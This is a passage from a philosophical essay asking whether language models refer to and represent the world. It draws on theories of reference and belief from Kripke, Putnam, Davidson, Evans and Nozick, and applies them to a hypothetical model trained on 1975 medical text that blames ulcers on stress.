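Deference can sometimes partly replace these attitudes. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word means whatever the speaker's did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that such uses are rare, and that acquiring a word from a community does not amount to deferring to it. Deferring requires an intention, though it can be implicit. A student who reads about Peano acquires a concept of him, and this concept explains her use of his name. If she later gave the name to an aardvark, a second concept would have to explain that use.

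They argue that models have nothing to play this role. Tokenizers divide text for efficiency, and the resulting tokens often don't match the units that carry meaning. The same vector encodes "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can also process brain scans or protein data, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words.

The claim about "bat" is too strong. It is true of the vector with which the token enters the network, but the layers then draw on the surrounding text, so the activations for "bat" in a passage about caves will differ from those in a passage about cricket. It is debatable whether this difference amounts to having two concepts, but it does mean that a model can distinguish the two uses, so an intention is less needed to fix the word's reference in ordinary passages. In a case like Sita's, where the speaker means something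 that the context does not suggest, there may be no fact about which meaning the word has for a model. Green accepts this consequence for "Aristotle", which he says will be ambiguous in a model that learned it from texts about both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, except where the context makes clear which man is meant.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, step 2 fails for the words that models produce. They say the output seems meaningful because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, and they allow that readers can gain knowledge this way. Still, their standard for human speakers requires beliefs about what words mean and how an audience will take them, with little demand for accuracy about other facts. Sita meets it even though she is wrong about what is in the window.

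### Copies, new names and designers' intentions

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, base their account of models on the fact that photocopies keep the meaning of the originals even though a photocopier has no intentions. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare comes loose and flies into a malfunctioning copier, the name on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference and distinguish it from basic reference, which only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions produce.

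Unlike photocopiers, models write sentences that nobody has written before, so Lederman and Mahowald first consider simpler programs. One program copies single words at random from its texts. Its words refer, but if it ever produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is a fluke and means nothing as a sentence. Another takes a real sentence and replaces each name in it with a name drawn at random. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which Lederman and Mahowald count as false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of its input. For language models, the corresponding feature is intelligibility, since training on intelligible text makes them produce intelligible text. The name-swapping program shows how little derivative reference has to do with truth, because it always preserves reference but would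 turn most true sentences about people's birthdays into false ones.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. If the writers of the training text had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had produced text with the same statistical properties, training would have yielded the same model. An externalist can accept this, since Putnam's speakers of 1750 could also have been the same while their word "water" referred to something else. But the example shows that a model can stay the same while the truth of its sentences changes.

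Copying earlier uses of a word cannot explain every case in which a model's words seem to refer. Suppose a user asks a model to write and name a short program, and the model calls it "Larkspur" and then describes how Larkspur handles errors. The name seems to refer to the program, although no earlier text used it that way. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation of such cases is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has these states if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. They say that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count new names as some evidence for such states.

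Koch offers a less ambitious explanation. A model without senses cannot name a thing by pointing to it, but it could introduce a name with a description, such as "Larkspur" for "the program below". Reference here does require something true, since the description has to fit the thing named. But it fits automatically, because the name refers to whatever the description fits. The model may still be wrong about other features of the program, such as how Larkspur handles errors.

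People who think reference requires intentions, but doubt that models have any, might look for them in the designers. A recorded announcement about a train refers to that train because railway staff set the system up to make such announcements. Similarly, developers want a model's "Paris" to stand for Paris. This proposal is close to Koch's view, but it relies on what the designers meant by the design rather than on what the design does. However, the designers have never heard of most of the people named in the training text. They can have only a general intention that words keep their usual reference, which may not settle which bearer of a common name is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem for the view that a model's name refers to its dominant causal source. On that view, if a famous boxer dominated the text about people called Muhammad, a model telling another Muhammad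 his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

Designers could secure reference to Peano without believing anything true about him. They presumably also intend their model to be accurate, but they can secure reference even if it is not.

### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch think the search for an intention, or a substitute for one, is unnecessary even in the human case. They reject the idea that ordinary speakers must defer to experts. People who defer to religious gurus instead of doctors about arthritis still mean arthritis by the word. Nobody is an expert on tallness, but people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have talked about quotation.

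They also reject Kripke's milder requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a word's reference. Their counterexample is Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form this intention. His neighbour explains the noise at night by telling him about a newborn daughter, Alpha. Alfred later complains that "this kid, Alpha, makes a ruckus at night", and he is plainly complaining about her. Kripke's aardvark example may show that an intention to rename something can break a chain of reference, but it does not follow that keeping the chain intact requires an intention to preserve it. Koch makes much the same point about later uses of a name, and Cappelen and Deutsch extend it to the moment a speaker learns the name.

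Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Alfred refuses only explicit deference. He got his concept of Alpha from the neighbour and this concept explains his complaint, and implicit deference involves nothing more. Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate a behavioural version of this reply and answer that Alfred will refuse to do whatever deferring is supposed to involve. It is less clear that he could refuse to have a concept that came from his neighbour. But if deference involves only this, it is close to the causal connection that Cappelen and Deutsch already accept.

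On their view, which they call pure externalism, reference depends only on a web of causal connections among speakers, who need not share any beliefs or attitudes. They do not try to say exactly which connections suffice, and they are writing about people. Their argument therefore removes an obstacle to thinking that language models refer, but it does not show that they do.

It also widens the gap between reference and truth. Burge's patient gave up his opinion about his thigh because he wanted to use "arthritis" as doctors do. Semantic deference can thus give a speaker a reason to drop false beliefs that conflict with how experts apply a word. The follower of the gurus has no such reason to drop beliefs that conflict with how doctors use "arthritis", but still refers to arthritis. On this view, a speaker can refer without even having true beliefs about language. Cappelen and Deutsch describe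 a character, loosely modelled on Noam Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is absurd but whose words refer like anyone else's. Luke at least had the true belief that others call Peano "Peano", but on this view he did not need that belief in order to refer.

Most of these accounts are about the words a model produces, whereas step 2 is about its representations, which may include internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière address those directly, and their conditions come closest to demanding accuracy. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and the system must have acquired the state because carrying that information helped. Patrick Butlin likewise holds that a system's function limits what it can represent. A state in the 1975 model could meet these conditions by responding with some reliability to whether the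 patient in a case report had an ulcer, even if the model was wrong about what causes ulcers. The model's word "ulcer" would also have the history that Mandelkern and Linzen describe, the continuity with earlier use that Koch asks for, and the kind of origin in meaningful text that Lederman and Mahowald require. It would have all of these even though the model named stress as the main cause, and naming a bacterium instead would not make the word satisfy any of the accounts better.

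## Whether reference requires being mostly right

Accounts of inherited reference leave so much room for error that they raise the question of whether there is any limit. On these accounts, a speaker can refer to gold even if she is wrong about what it weighs, what it costs and where it comes from. But if she were wrong about everything, including whether gold is a metal or something people can touch, it would be hard to see why her word refers to gold at all. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can refer to things while being wrong about nearly everything.

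If nobody could represent the world without being mostly right about it, the argument from modelling speakers to modelling the world would be stronger. Its third step, that a model's representations are about the world, would then do much to establish the fourth, that those representations show how the world is.

### Charity as a condition of interpretation

The best-known argument of this kind is Donald Davidson's. He considers someone trying to understand a stranger's language without a dictionary or a bilingual helper, a task he calls radical interpretation. At best, the interpreter can tell which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and when. Whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but he starts out knowing neither.

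Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates the problem with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past, and a companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he sees well and has a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat. His listener can decide between these interpretations because they share the rest of their language and most of their beliefs.

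A radical interpreter has no such background, so Davidson has him assume agreement from the start. As far as possible, he gives each of the stranger's sentences a truth condition that he believes holds just when she accepts the sentence. If she accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, he takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. This is the principle of charity. Davidson thinks interpretation could not begin without it, so he does not regard it as generosity. He writes that "if we want to understand others, we must count them right in most matters".

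The principle allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain. If the stranger accepts the rain sentence while somebody is hosing down the window, she has presumably made a mistake. Davidson argues that the interpreter can recognise it as a mistake about rain only because the stranger is usually right about rain.

Davidson makes a similar claim about single subjects in "Thought and Talk" (1975). He writes that there must be "endless true beliefs about the subject matter" before an object can be part of what a belief is about (quoted in Stoutland, *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*). His example is the ancients who believed that the earth was flat. The earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star, and he asks whether people who believed none of this were thinking about the earth at all.

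Most people would probably say that the ancients were thinking about the earth, since they stood on it and ploughed it. But the requirement to be mostly right is weaker than the example suggests, because true beliefs are easy to come by. The ancients believed that the earth was bigger than a house, bore their weight and had olive trees growing on it. Even Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, and a false one, presumably believes that Peano was a person and had parents. A speaker can have any number of true beliefs like these and still be wrong about everything anyone would want to ask her.

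### From agreement to truth

So far, charity only makes the stranger agree with the interpreter, and both of them could be wrong. Davidson had two ways of getting from agreement to truth. One was to imagine an interpreter who knows everything. He too would have to interpret the stranger as mostly agreeing with him, and since all his opinions are true, most of hers would be true. Critics have replied that this argument works only if an interpretation reached through charity has to be correct. Someone who regards charity as a useful working rule that might give wrong results for a sufficiently deluded speaker has no reason to accept that.

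The other way relies on what causes beliefs. If cows regularly cause a person to accept a certain sentence, an interpreter should take the sentence to be about cows, and it will then usually be true when she accepts it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson holds that the truth of a person's beliefs cannot be wholly independent of her having them, because causes help fix what beliefs are about. But a belief about a cow has other causes too, including the light that reaches the eye and the activity in the brain. Davidson answers in *Externalisms* that singling out the cow requires two creatures who respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. The two lines of causes meet at the cow, since each creature has its own retinas and brain. One of them can then go wrong, for instance by saying "cow" in response to a fake cow when the other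 does not.

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson concluded that most of a person's beliefs must be true. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he wrote that there was no paper he would more like to rewrite, mainly because readers had taken him to deny that perception plays any part in our beliefs about the world. He had meant that perception connects our beliefs to the world causally. When someone sees that it is snowing, for example, falling snow causes the belief that it is snowing.

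This is persuasive for beliefs about snow and cows. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* accordingly describes Davidson as holding that beliefs are about their causes "in the most basic cases". The belief that stress causes ulcers is not a basic case. Doctors reached it by inference, and its causes included anxious patients, textbooks and, indirectly, a bacterium. An interpreter who took "stress" to mean the bacterium in order to make the doctors right would have misunderstood them.

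Philosophers also disagree about whether truth or reference comes first. Stoutland reads Davidson as holding that words relate to things only because most of the sentences speakers accept are true. A realist about truth can agree that most beliefs are true, perhaps because a species with mostly false beliefs would have died out, but will explain reference separately. On the realist's view, the beliefs would have been about the same objects even if they had been false. Kripke's and Putnam's cases favour the realist on individual names and kinds. They do not refute Davidson's general claim, because even someone who is wrong about Gödel is right about many other things, such as what a book is.

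### Knowledge and justification

Timothy Williamson agrees with Davidson that the way reference works helps to explain why beliefs tend to be true. In *Philosophical "Intuitions" and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004), he finds evolutionary explanations of this tendency unsatisfactory because they assume what they should explain. But he replaces Davidson's principle with the principle that reference maximises knowledge rather than truth. *Interpretation and knowledge maximization* (2012) states the proposal in terms of an idealised interpreter. The interpretation is correct to the extent that it maximises the number of judgements in which the person being interpreted shows knowledge.

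The difference matters when beliefs are true by accident. Suppose a man thinks he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a woman in the room and decides that she is a widow, plays the cello and grew up in Trieste. He is wrong on every count, but by coincidence it is all true of a woman abroad whom he has never heard of. Williamson uses roughly this kind of case. An interpreter who simply maximised truth would have some reason to say that the man's thoughts are about the woman abroad, which is absurd. Even if they were about her, they would not be knowledge, because people's faces don't reveal such things. He does know a few things about the woman in the room, such as where she is standing.

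The proposal also handles Luke's case better than truth maximisation does. His message that Peano proved incompleteness would be true if his word "Peano" referred to Gödel, but he would not know it, since he got it from somebody's mistake about Peano. Changing the reference would therefore add no knowledge. Likewise, giving "stress" a meaning that made the 1975 doctors' opinion about ulcers true would not increase what they knew. *Interpretation and knowledge maximization* argues against Williamson's principle and two weaker versions of it. But even if the principle is right, the doctors were still mistaken about ulcers.

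Imogen Dickie's *Fixing Reference* (2015) connects reference with justification instead. *The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, Dickie's summary of the book, compares thinking about an object to focusing a telescope on it. A focused telescope may still deliver wrong information if there is dust on its mirror or a cloud of cosmic dust in the way. Without such bad luck, the information will match the object.

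Dickie derives her account from two simpler principles. A belief that something is F is true if and only if the object it is about is F, and a justified belief is one that the believer would be unlucky to get wrong. She combines them to say, as a first approximation, that a body of beliefs is about an object if and only if that object is the one whose properties the believer would be unlucky to get wrong, given how she justifies those beliefs. The relevant way of justifying beliefs depends on the kind of thought, and Jones's *Review of Imogen Dickie, Fixing Reference* uses Dickie's term "proprietary justification" for it. Someone looking at a grapefruit justifies her beliefs about it by attending to what she sees, while someone using a proper name does so by carefully accepting what other people tell her.

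Dickie's account does not maximise anything. She says that nothing in it favours interpretations on which bad luck is rare, so a thinker could in principle be unlucky repeatedly. If Schmidt did the work, Gödel's admirers have been unlucky in this sense, since the way they accepted what they heard is normally sensible. Although Dickie's account concerns particular objects rather than diseases, something similar seems true of a doctor who looks at an ulcer through an endoscope. He would be unlucky to be wrong about its size or position. He forms his opinion about its cause in a different way, and that opinion can be false even when the endoscope is clean.

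This account connects reference more closely to the facts than Kripke's does, because it requires a way of forming beliefs that normally gets things right. Applying it to a language model would require explaining what careful acceptance of testimony amounts to in a system that learns by predicting text. It would not be enough to say that the model repeats what people say, since a gullible listener does that too.

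### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

A mistake can also change what a word refers to. Gareth Evans used this point in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) against the view that a name always refers to whatever stands at the start of its chain of use. His example was "Madagascar", a form of which once named part of the African mainland. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a slightly simplified version. Marco Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it for whatever they use it for, but he comes to believe that the place is an island. His book passes on both the name and the belief, and for the next two centuries European mapmakers draw a large island off the east coast of Africa and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, comes across a large island there and takes it to be the one on his map. (In reality he called it Saint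 Lawrence, and the name "Madagascar" came later.) Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive change in reference in the sixteenth century.

Everyone in the story intends to use the name as earlier speakers did, and the chain leads back to the mainland. Yet "Madagascar" now names the island. The sentence "Madagascar is an island" was therefore false when Polo wrote it and is true today, because the name now refers to a different place. The change did not make him right about everything, since his book also put a great many elephants there, which fits the mainland but not the island.

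On Evans's own dominant-source theory, a source can dominate because it supplies more of the information speakers associate with a name or because its information matters more to them. He imagined that an impostor had replaced Napoleon late in his career. The name would still refer to the original man, because most of what historians associate with it would come from him, so they would believe some false things about Napoleon, such as that he fought at Waterloo. If the impostor had taken over early enough, the name would refer to the impostor.

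Another of Evans's examples shows how such a change can happen gradually. A youth known as Turnip leaves a Scottish village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old people who remember Turnip wrongly think that he has returned. When they say "Here comes Turnip for his coffee", they say something false about the youth who left. If they learned the truth, they would say that the hermit was not Turnip. But younger villagers learn to call the hermit "Turnip" without knowing about the youth, and Evans thinks that once the old people have died, "Turnip" can become the hermit's name.

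Other philosophers explain the change without Evans's theory. Devitt points out that people connect a name with its bearer when they first give the name and again whenever they use it for something in front of them. If sailors keep saying "Madagascar" while looking at the island, these later connections can outweigh the original one. Burgess explains the difference from Kripke's Gödel case by distinguishing intentions about a particular thing from intentions to refer to whatever fits a description. Presumably the sailors meant *that* island, whereas nobody who says "Gödel" has Schmidt in mind. Michaelson suggests that an utterance can begin a new use of a name without anyone intending it. Whether it does may depend on later events, especially whether people come to use the name routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions on the new object.

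These explanations all depend on which object people are dealing with when they use a word and learn things to say with it, not on how many false things they believe. A false theory of what causes ulcers did not threaten the word's reference to ulcers. That reference would have been at risk if several generations of doctors had examined only stomach cancers under the name "ulcer" and nobody had been left who could point out the mix-up.

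A defender of the view that reference requires being mostly right could give up the claim about words and keep it for thoughts. Evans set a higher standard for thinking about an object than for using its name. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these two parts of Evans's work conflict, since acquiring a name seems to be enough to let a person think about its bearer. Even if the higher standard is right, it concerns whether a thinker can tell which object she has in mind, and she could do that while holding a false theory about it.

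### What Putnam's experts have to get right

Putnam's division of linguistic labour seems to require some true beliefs in the community, though not necessarily in each member. If the jewellers and assayers had sorted metals at random, or had all accepted iron pyrites and rejected gold, relying on them would not have connected anyone's word with gold. So where a community's use of a word depends on experts, the experts must be right often enough when they say "this is gold" and "this isn't".

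They also need some true general beliefs about how to tell one substance from another. Medieval and early modern assayers, for instance, knew that nitric acid dissolves silver and copper but leaves gold. Such tests need only work for the samples that people are likely to encounter. In 1750 nobody could have told water from XYZ, but people could still refer to water because there was no XYZ on Earth.

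Experts could identify gold without knowing what it was. Many people who worked with metals in those centuries believed that all metals were compounds of mercury and sulphur, and that the right treatment would turn lead into gold. The acid test worked whether or not the person using it believed this. Similarly, a doctor in 1975 could find an ulcer with an X-ray or an endoscope while being wrong about its cause.

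The separation is less clear when experts use a theory to classify cases. If doctors had counted a sore as an ulcer only when they thought stress had caused it, their mistake about causes would also have made them wrong about which patients had ulcers. It might even have become unclear what "ulcer" referred to. In fact, they identified ulcers by the damage they could see.

### Words for things that do not exist

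Sometimes an error does leave a word with no referent. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from materials as they burned. They said a candle under a jar went out because the air could hold no more phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning materials instead take up a component of air that he named oxygen. They release nothing that does what phlogiston was supposed to do, so philosophers usually say the word referred to nothing.

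The word "phlogiston" did not refer to oxygen, so chemists who used it did not merely have false beliefs about oxygen, even though oxygen was involved in their experiments. They had introduced the word for something that leaves a burning candle, but burning consumes oxygen from the air. They also had no sample of phlogiston to point to, as people had lumps of gold.

Joseph Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" is harder to judge. In the 1770s he used it for a gas he had collected, mainly oxygen, which made candles burn brightly and left him feeling light and easy when he breathed it. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that the phrase referred to oxygen in these reports, but referred to nothing on other occasions, when Priestley used it to mean "air from which phlogiston has been removed". If Kitcher is right, contact with a sample can fix what a phrase refers to even when the phrase misdescribes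 it.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used one method twice, with different results. In 1846 he inferred from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that there was an unknown planet further out, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he had told them to look. In 1859 he inferred from irregularities in the motion of Mercury that something was orbiting closer to the sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's motion without it. Le Verrier was also wrong about Neptune's average distance from the sun, which he put at about 36 times the earth's when it is about 30. He still referred to Neptune, because there was a planet disturbing Uranus.

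A word introduced for whatever plays a certain part therefore refers only if its users are right that something plays roughly that part. This is a small amount of truth, and it is separate from the amount that Davidson's principle requires. The phlogiston chemists were right about candles, jars, metals and each other, so an interpreter could count them right about most things and still find that "phlogiston", one of their most important words, referred to nothing. Medicine in 1975 may have had such words too. If no type of character makes people prone to ulcers, "ulcer personality" referred to nothing, even though "ulcer" referred to ulcers throughout.

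### How much truth charity guarantees

Even if Davidson is right that most of anyone's beliefs are true, a person's beliefs about a particular subject could all be false if there are few enough of them. Suppose a doctor has 10,000 beliefs and 95% of them are true. (The numbers are only for illustration, since beliefs are hard to count and nobody knows what share charity would require.) If she has 500 or fewer beliefs about the causes of disease, all of them could be among her 500 false beliefs. In general, if *N* is her total number of beliefs and *f* is the fraction that are false, a group of *s* beliefs must contain at least *s* − *fN* truths. If *s* is no larger than *fN*, the group may contain none.

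Davidson's claim about single subjects does not help much, because true beliefs are easy to accumulate. The doctor believes that ulcers are smaller than houses, ships and countries. Each of these beliefs raises the proportion of her beliefs about ulcers that are true, without making her any better at curing them.

Davidson infers in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" that there is a legitimate presumption in favour of any individual belief that coheres with most of a person's other beliefs. But such a presumption can favour a false belief, and in 1975 it would have favoured the belief that stress causes ulcers. That belief fitted well with the effects of acid-reducing treatment and with the general conviction that nothing could live in the stomach, whereas the idea of an infection did not.

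A speaker can also have mostly true beliefs without tracking the truth, because interpretation can make a belief true by adjusting what it is about. Suppose that in 1750 a speaker on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a different liquid, both say "Rivers contain water." They are in the same state of mind, and both are right, because each speaker's word "water" refers to whatever liquid is in her own rivers. Neither is sensitive to which liquid that is.

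Even with the meanings of the words fixed, a person can be mostly right without being sensitive to the facts. Suppose a patient in 1975 reads a book containing a thousand statements about ulcers, 950 of them true, and believes them all. The author checked some of the statements against case records and copied the rest from an older book without checking them. If the facts behind the copied statements had been different, the book would still have contained those statements and the patient would still have believed them. Most of them may be true, but only because the older author happened to be right.

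## Representing that something is so and representing that people say so

The patient with the book of a thousand statements about ulcers believed what he read. A librarian can index the same book without believing any of it. She enters "stress" under "ulcers, causes of". Her entry and the patient's belief are both about ulcers, but her entry is correct if the author blames stress, whatever actually causes ulcers, while his belief is correct only if stress causes them.

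The librarian has recorded a reported claim, "people say that p", while the patient accepts p itself. Let p be the claim that stress is the main cause of ulcers. In 1975 p was false, but it was true that people said p. A model trained on the writing of that time would presumably have some internal state that leads it to write "stress" when someone asks what causes ulcers, and this state could represent either p or the reported claim. The theories of reference discussed so far might establish that the state is about stress and ulcers, but they could not establish which of the two claims it represents, because both are about stress and ulcers.

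The claim that people say something is partly about people, but a state may be able to represent that claim even if no part of the state refers to them. A theory of reference might therefore not help here. The librarian's index entry contains no word for the author, yet anyone who knows what an index is for takes it to record what the book says. Similarly, the sentence "The defendant left at nine" is correct in a court transcript if a witness said it, but correct in the judge's findings only if the defendant left at nine.

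Whether the 1975 model is mistaken depends on what its state represents. If the state represents that people blame stress for ulcers, it is accurate, and everything else the model represents might be accurate too. But the model would then represent only people's opinions about ulcers, even where those opinions are right.

### Tracking and reliability

One way to choose between the two contents is to ask what the state depends on. The best-known account of such dependence comes from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where it is part of a theory of knowledge. People can have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and Nozick wanted to exclude such luck. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his theory, a person knows that p if and only if p is true, the person believes it, and two conditionals hold:

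- If p were not true, the person would not believe that p.
- If p were true, the person would believe that p.

Epistemologists call these conditions sensitivity and adherence. Becker and Black, who edited a volume on sensitivity, find earlier versions of sensitivity in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976), and describe the underlying idea as an ability to tell situations in which p is true from those in which it is not. Nozick's conditions work well as a definition of truth-tracking, though many philosophers reject them as a definition of knowledge. A system tracks the truth of p when it would not represent p if p were false, and would represent p if p were true.

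The conditionals need two qualifications, which Baumann also mentions in *Is Knowledge Safe?*. They cover only situations close to the actual one, so a doctor can track whether an ulcer is bleeding even though an elaborate hoax could fool her. They also hold fixed the method used to form the belief. Nozick's example is a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she found out by looking at him, and looking would have shown her if he had been ill. For a language model, the method presumably includes the training procedure, so the question is what the same procedure would have produced from the text people would have written if p had been false.

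Plain reliability is being right in a high proportion of the cases that actually come up. Suppose a forecaster in a desert town predicts a dry day every morning, and it rains there on five days a year. He is right on 360 days out of 365, but on each of those dry days he would have made the same prediction even if rain had been coming. His forecasts satisfy adherence, as any unvarying forecast would, but not sensitivity. Conversely, a doctor who is wrong about most of medicine may still track whether her patient has a fever, because she uses a thermometer.

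A state that follows accepted opinion perfectly is present just when competent speakers accept p, so it tracks the reported claim. It also tracks p if speakers would have accepted p had it been true and rejected it had it been false, provided that the state would still have followed their opinion in those situations. The claim that Paris is in France meets these conditions. In 1975, doctors blamed ulcers on stress. They satisfied adherence, because they would also have blamed stress if it had been the cause, but they failed sensitivity, because stress was not the cause.

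The Paris case shows that tracking doesn't settle the content of a state either. Whether a state follows the facts about Paris or people's opinions about it, the state tracks both where Paris is and where people say it is. Some philosophers therefore look at what the state is for, as one does with the librarian's index.

### Richard I and John

Before ChatGPT was released, Patrick Butlin argued that what a system represents depends on its function. A descriptive representation has the function of carrying information about some state of affairs, and a part of a system acquires this function by helping the whole system do what it is supposed to do. So one can infer what a system's internal states probably represent by working out what information its task requires.

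Butlin applied this to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 and had trained to predict the next word. If GPT-3 correctly answers that Richard I was king of England immediately before John, it might represent that John succeeded Richard I, or it might represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation because GPT-3's task was to continue texts in likely ways, which requires information about words and their order. People also used GPT-3 to answer trivia questions, and it got 64.3% right on one test without being given any examples. But Butlin holds that only the function that guided an artefact's design can fix what its states represent, not the uses people find for it later.

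Butlin contrasts GPT-3 with a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. The chatbot also receives only text, but its task is to reach the right diagnosis. It would most likely do this by building a description of the patient, which might include a red patch of skin on the calf. If the description is wrong, the advice will probably be wrong. Butlin concludes that such a chatbot may represent skin and rashes, while a pure language model represents only facts about text.

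Butlin brings in deference only after this. A chatbot that mistakes a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin for a tattoo should change how it uses the word when the user corrects it, and this helps to explain how it could share the ordinary concept. But it can share that concept only if it is the kind of system that represents things on people's skin. On this view, learning words from competent speakers is not enough to make a predictor's states represent the world.

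Suppose that in 1975 a predictor and a medical chatbot both give "stress" as the cause of ulcers. On Butlin's account, the predictor has succeeded because people did write that, while the chatbot has given bad medical advice because it misrepresents ulcers.

However, one of his reasons for preferring the explanation in terms of common sentences is weak. He says that GPT-3 can be expected to reproduce common misconceptions, but so can people. The patient who tells his friends that stress causes ulcers is repeating a misconception, and his belief is still about ulcers. Errors copied from other people show that a state does not track the truth, but they don't show whether it represents a false claim about the world or a true one about what people say.

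Herrmann and Levinstein criticise the more general inference from a system's goal to the way it achieves that goal. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, yet people track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped. Similarly, a system trained only to predict text might track the truth as a means of doing so. For example, a till receipt for items costing £4, £7 and £12 will almost certainly end with a total of £23, and a system that can add will predict this better than one that has only learned which totals are common.

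Butlin could accept this without giving up his theory, because he holds that a system's states represent whatever is relevant to its task. If sums are relevant to predicting receipts, a predictor could represent sums, and his claim that predictors represent only text would be too strong. But the example works only because tills add correctly. If every till added 10% to the correct total, the best predictor would predict the inflated total.

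### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, final version published in February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière also start from function but reach a more favourable view of language models. Their account requires that training selected a state for the information it carries. They call next-token prediction a model's proximate function, and allow that the model may also have ultimate functions, which are broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

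Their more tentative argument is that pre-training alone can sometimes produce such functions. Each fact can be worded in many ways, so a network can often predict sentences using less space if it represents the underlying facts than if it memorises the sentences. They think this probably happens only in limited domains, and their main example is the Othello model. The same argument applies to errors. Thousands of differently worded sentences in the medical literature of 1975 attributed ulcers to stress, and a network could save just as much space by representing that one false claim, or by representing that people made it.

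Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on post-training. They imagine developers showing judges pairs of answers, asking them to prefer the more truthful one, and then adjusting the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help produce accurate answers survive this process because they contribute to that accuracy. Success now depends on whether answers fit the facts, not just on whether they resemble text. A model trained this way can still make mistakes, because what matters is that its states have the function of being accurate, and a state can fail to perform its function.

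The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about something, since models are already impressive without it. They reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters, and that many simple animals have internal states with meaning. Suppose one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes through only pre-training but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. Because they emphasize history, they hold that states which owe their content to post-training in the first model would lack that content in the second. Yet the two models would write the same things, and no examination of their activations could tell them apart. If this is right, researchers cannot in general discover what a state represents from the state alone.

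A more serious difficulty for the argument from post-training is that judges can only choose the answer they believe is true, and they may be wrong. If developers had asked doctors in 1975 to compare an answer that blamed stomach ulcers on stress with one that blamed an infection, the doctors would have rated the stress answer as more accurate. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation toward human beliefs rather than the world.

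*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports Coelho Mollo and Millière on this point. Human feedback tends to select against unsuitable answers because they are unsuitable, so whether answers are true has played a causal role in shaping the model. This is plausible where the judges know the facts. If doctors in 1975 had rejected the answer that ulcers never bleed, it would have been because ulcers do bleed. But they would have approved the answer about stress whether or not it was true.

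It follows that either the model's states have different functions for different subjects, or a single mechanism has the function of tracking truth and fails on ulcers. Which is true depends on how finely we divide up what training selects. If training selected a general mechanism for working out answers, and that mechanism won approval mostly by being right, then "stress" was a failure of the mechanism. If training selected many separate associations, the one between ulcers and stress survived only because it matched what the judges believed. Theories of function don't provide a rule in advance for counting mechanisms, and the answer probably varies between models.

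What developers want from the judges also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between using judges to extend the developers' own beliefs to new cases and using them as evidence, including evidence of what a community believes. Developers would have a reason to correct the doctors' answer about stress if they wanted to know about ulcers, but not if they wanted to know what a community believes. In 1975, they would not have known that the answer needed correcting. Some later training methods rely less on judges' opinions, for example by running a model's code to see whether it works.

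### Standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make it useful to call an internal state a belief. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is right reasonably often on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. They link this requirement to Davidson's principle of charity and, like him, do not require accuracy on every subject. They considered asking only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but decided that reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain a model's success. They make a partial exception for models trained on specially chosen text, which might form inaccurate beliefs even if nothing is wrong with how they learn. A model trained only on text up to 1975 seems to be such a case, since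 its opinion about ulcers would be false but hard to call unreasonable.

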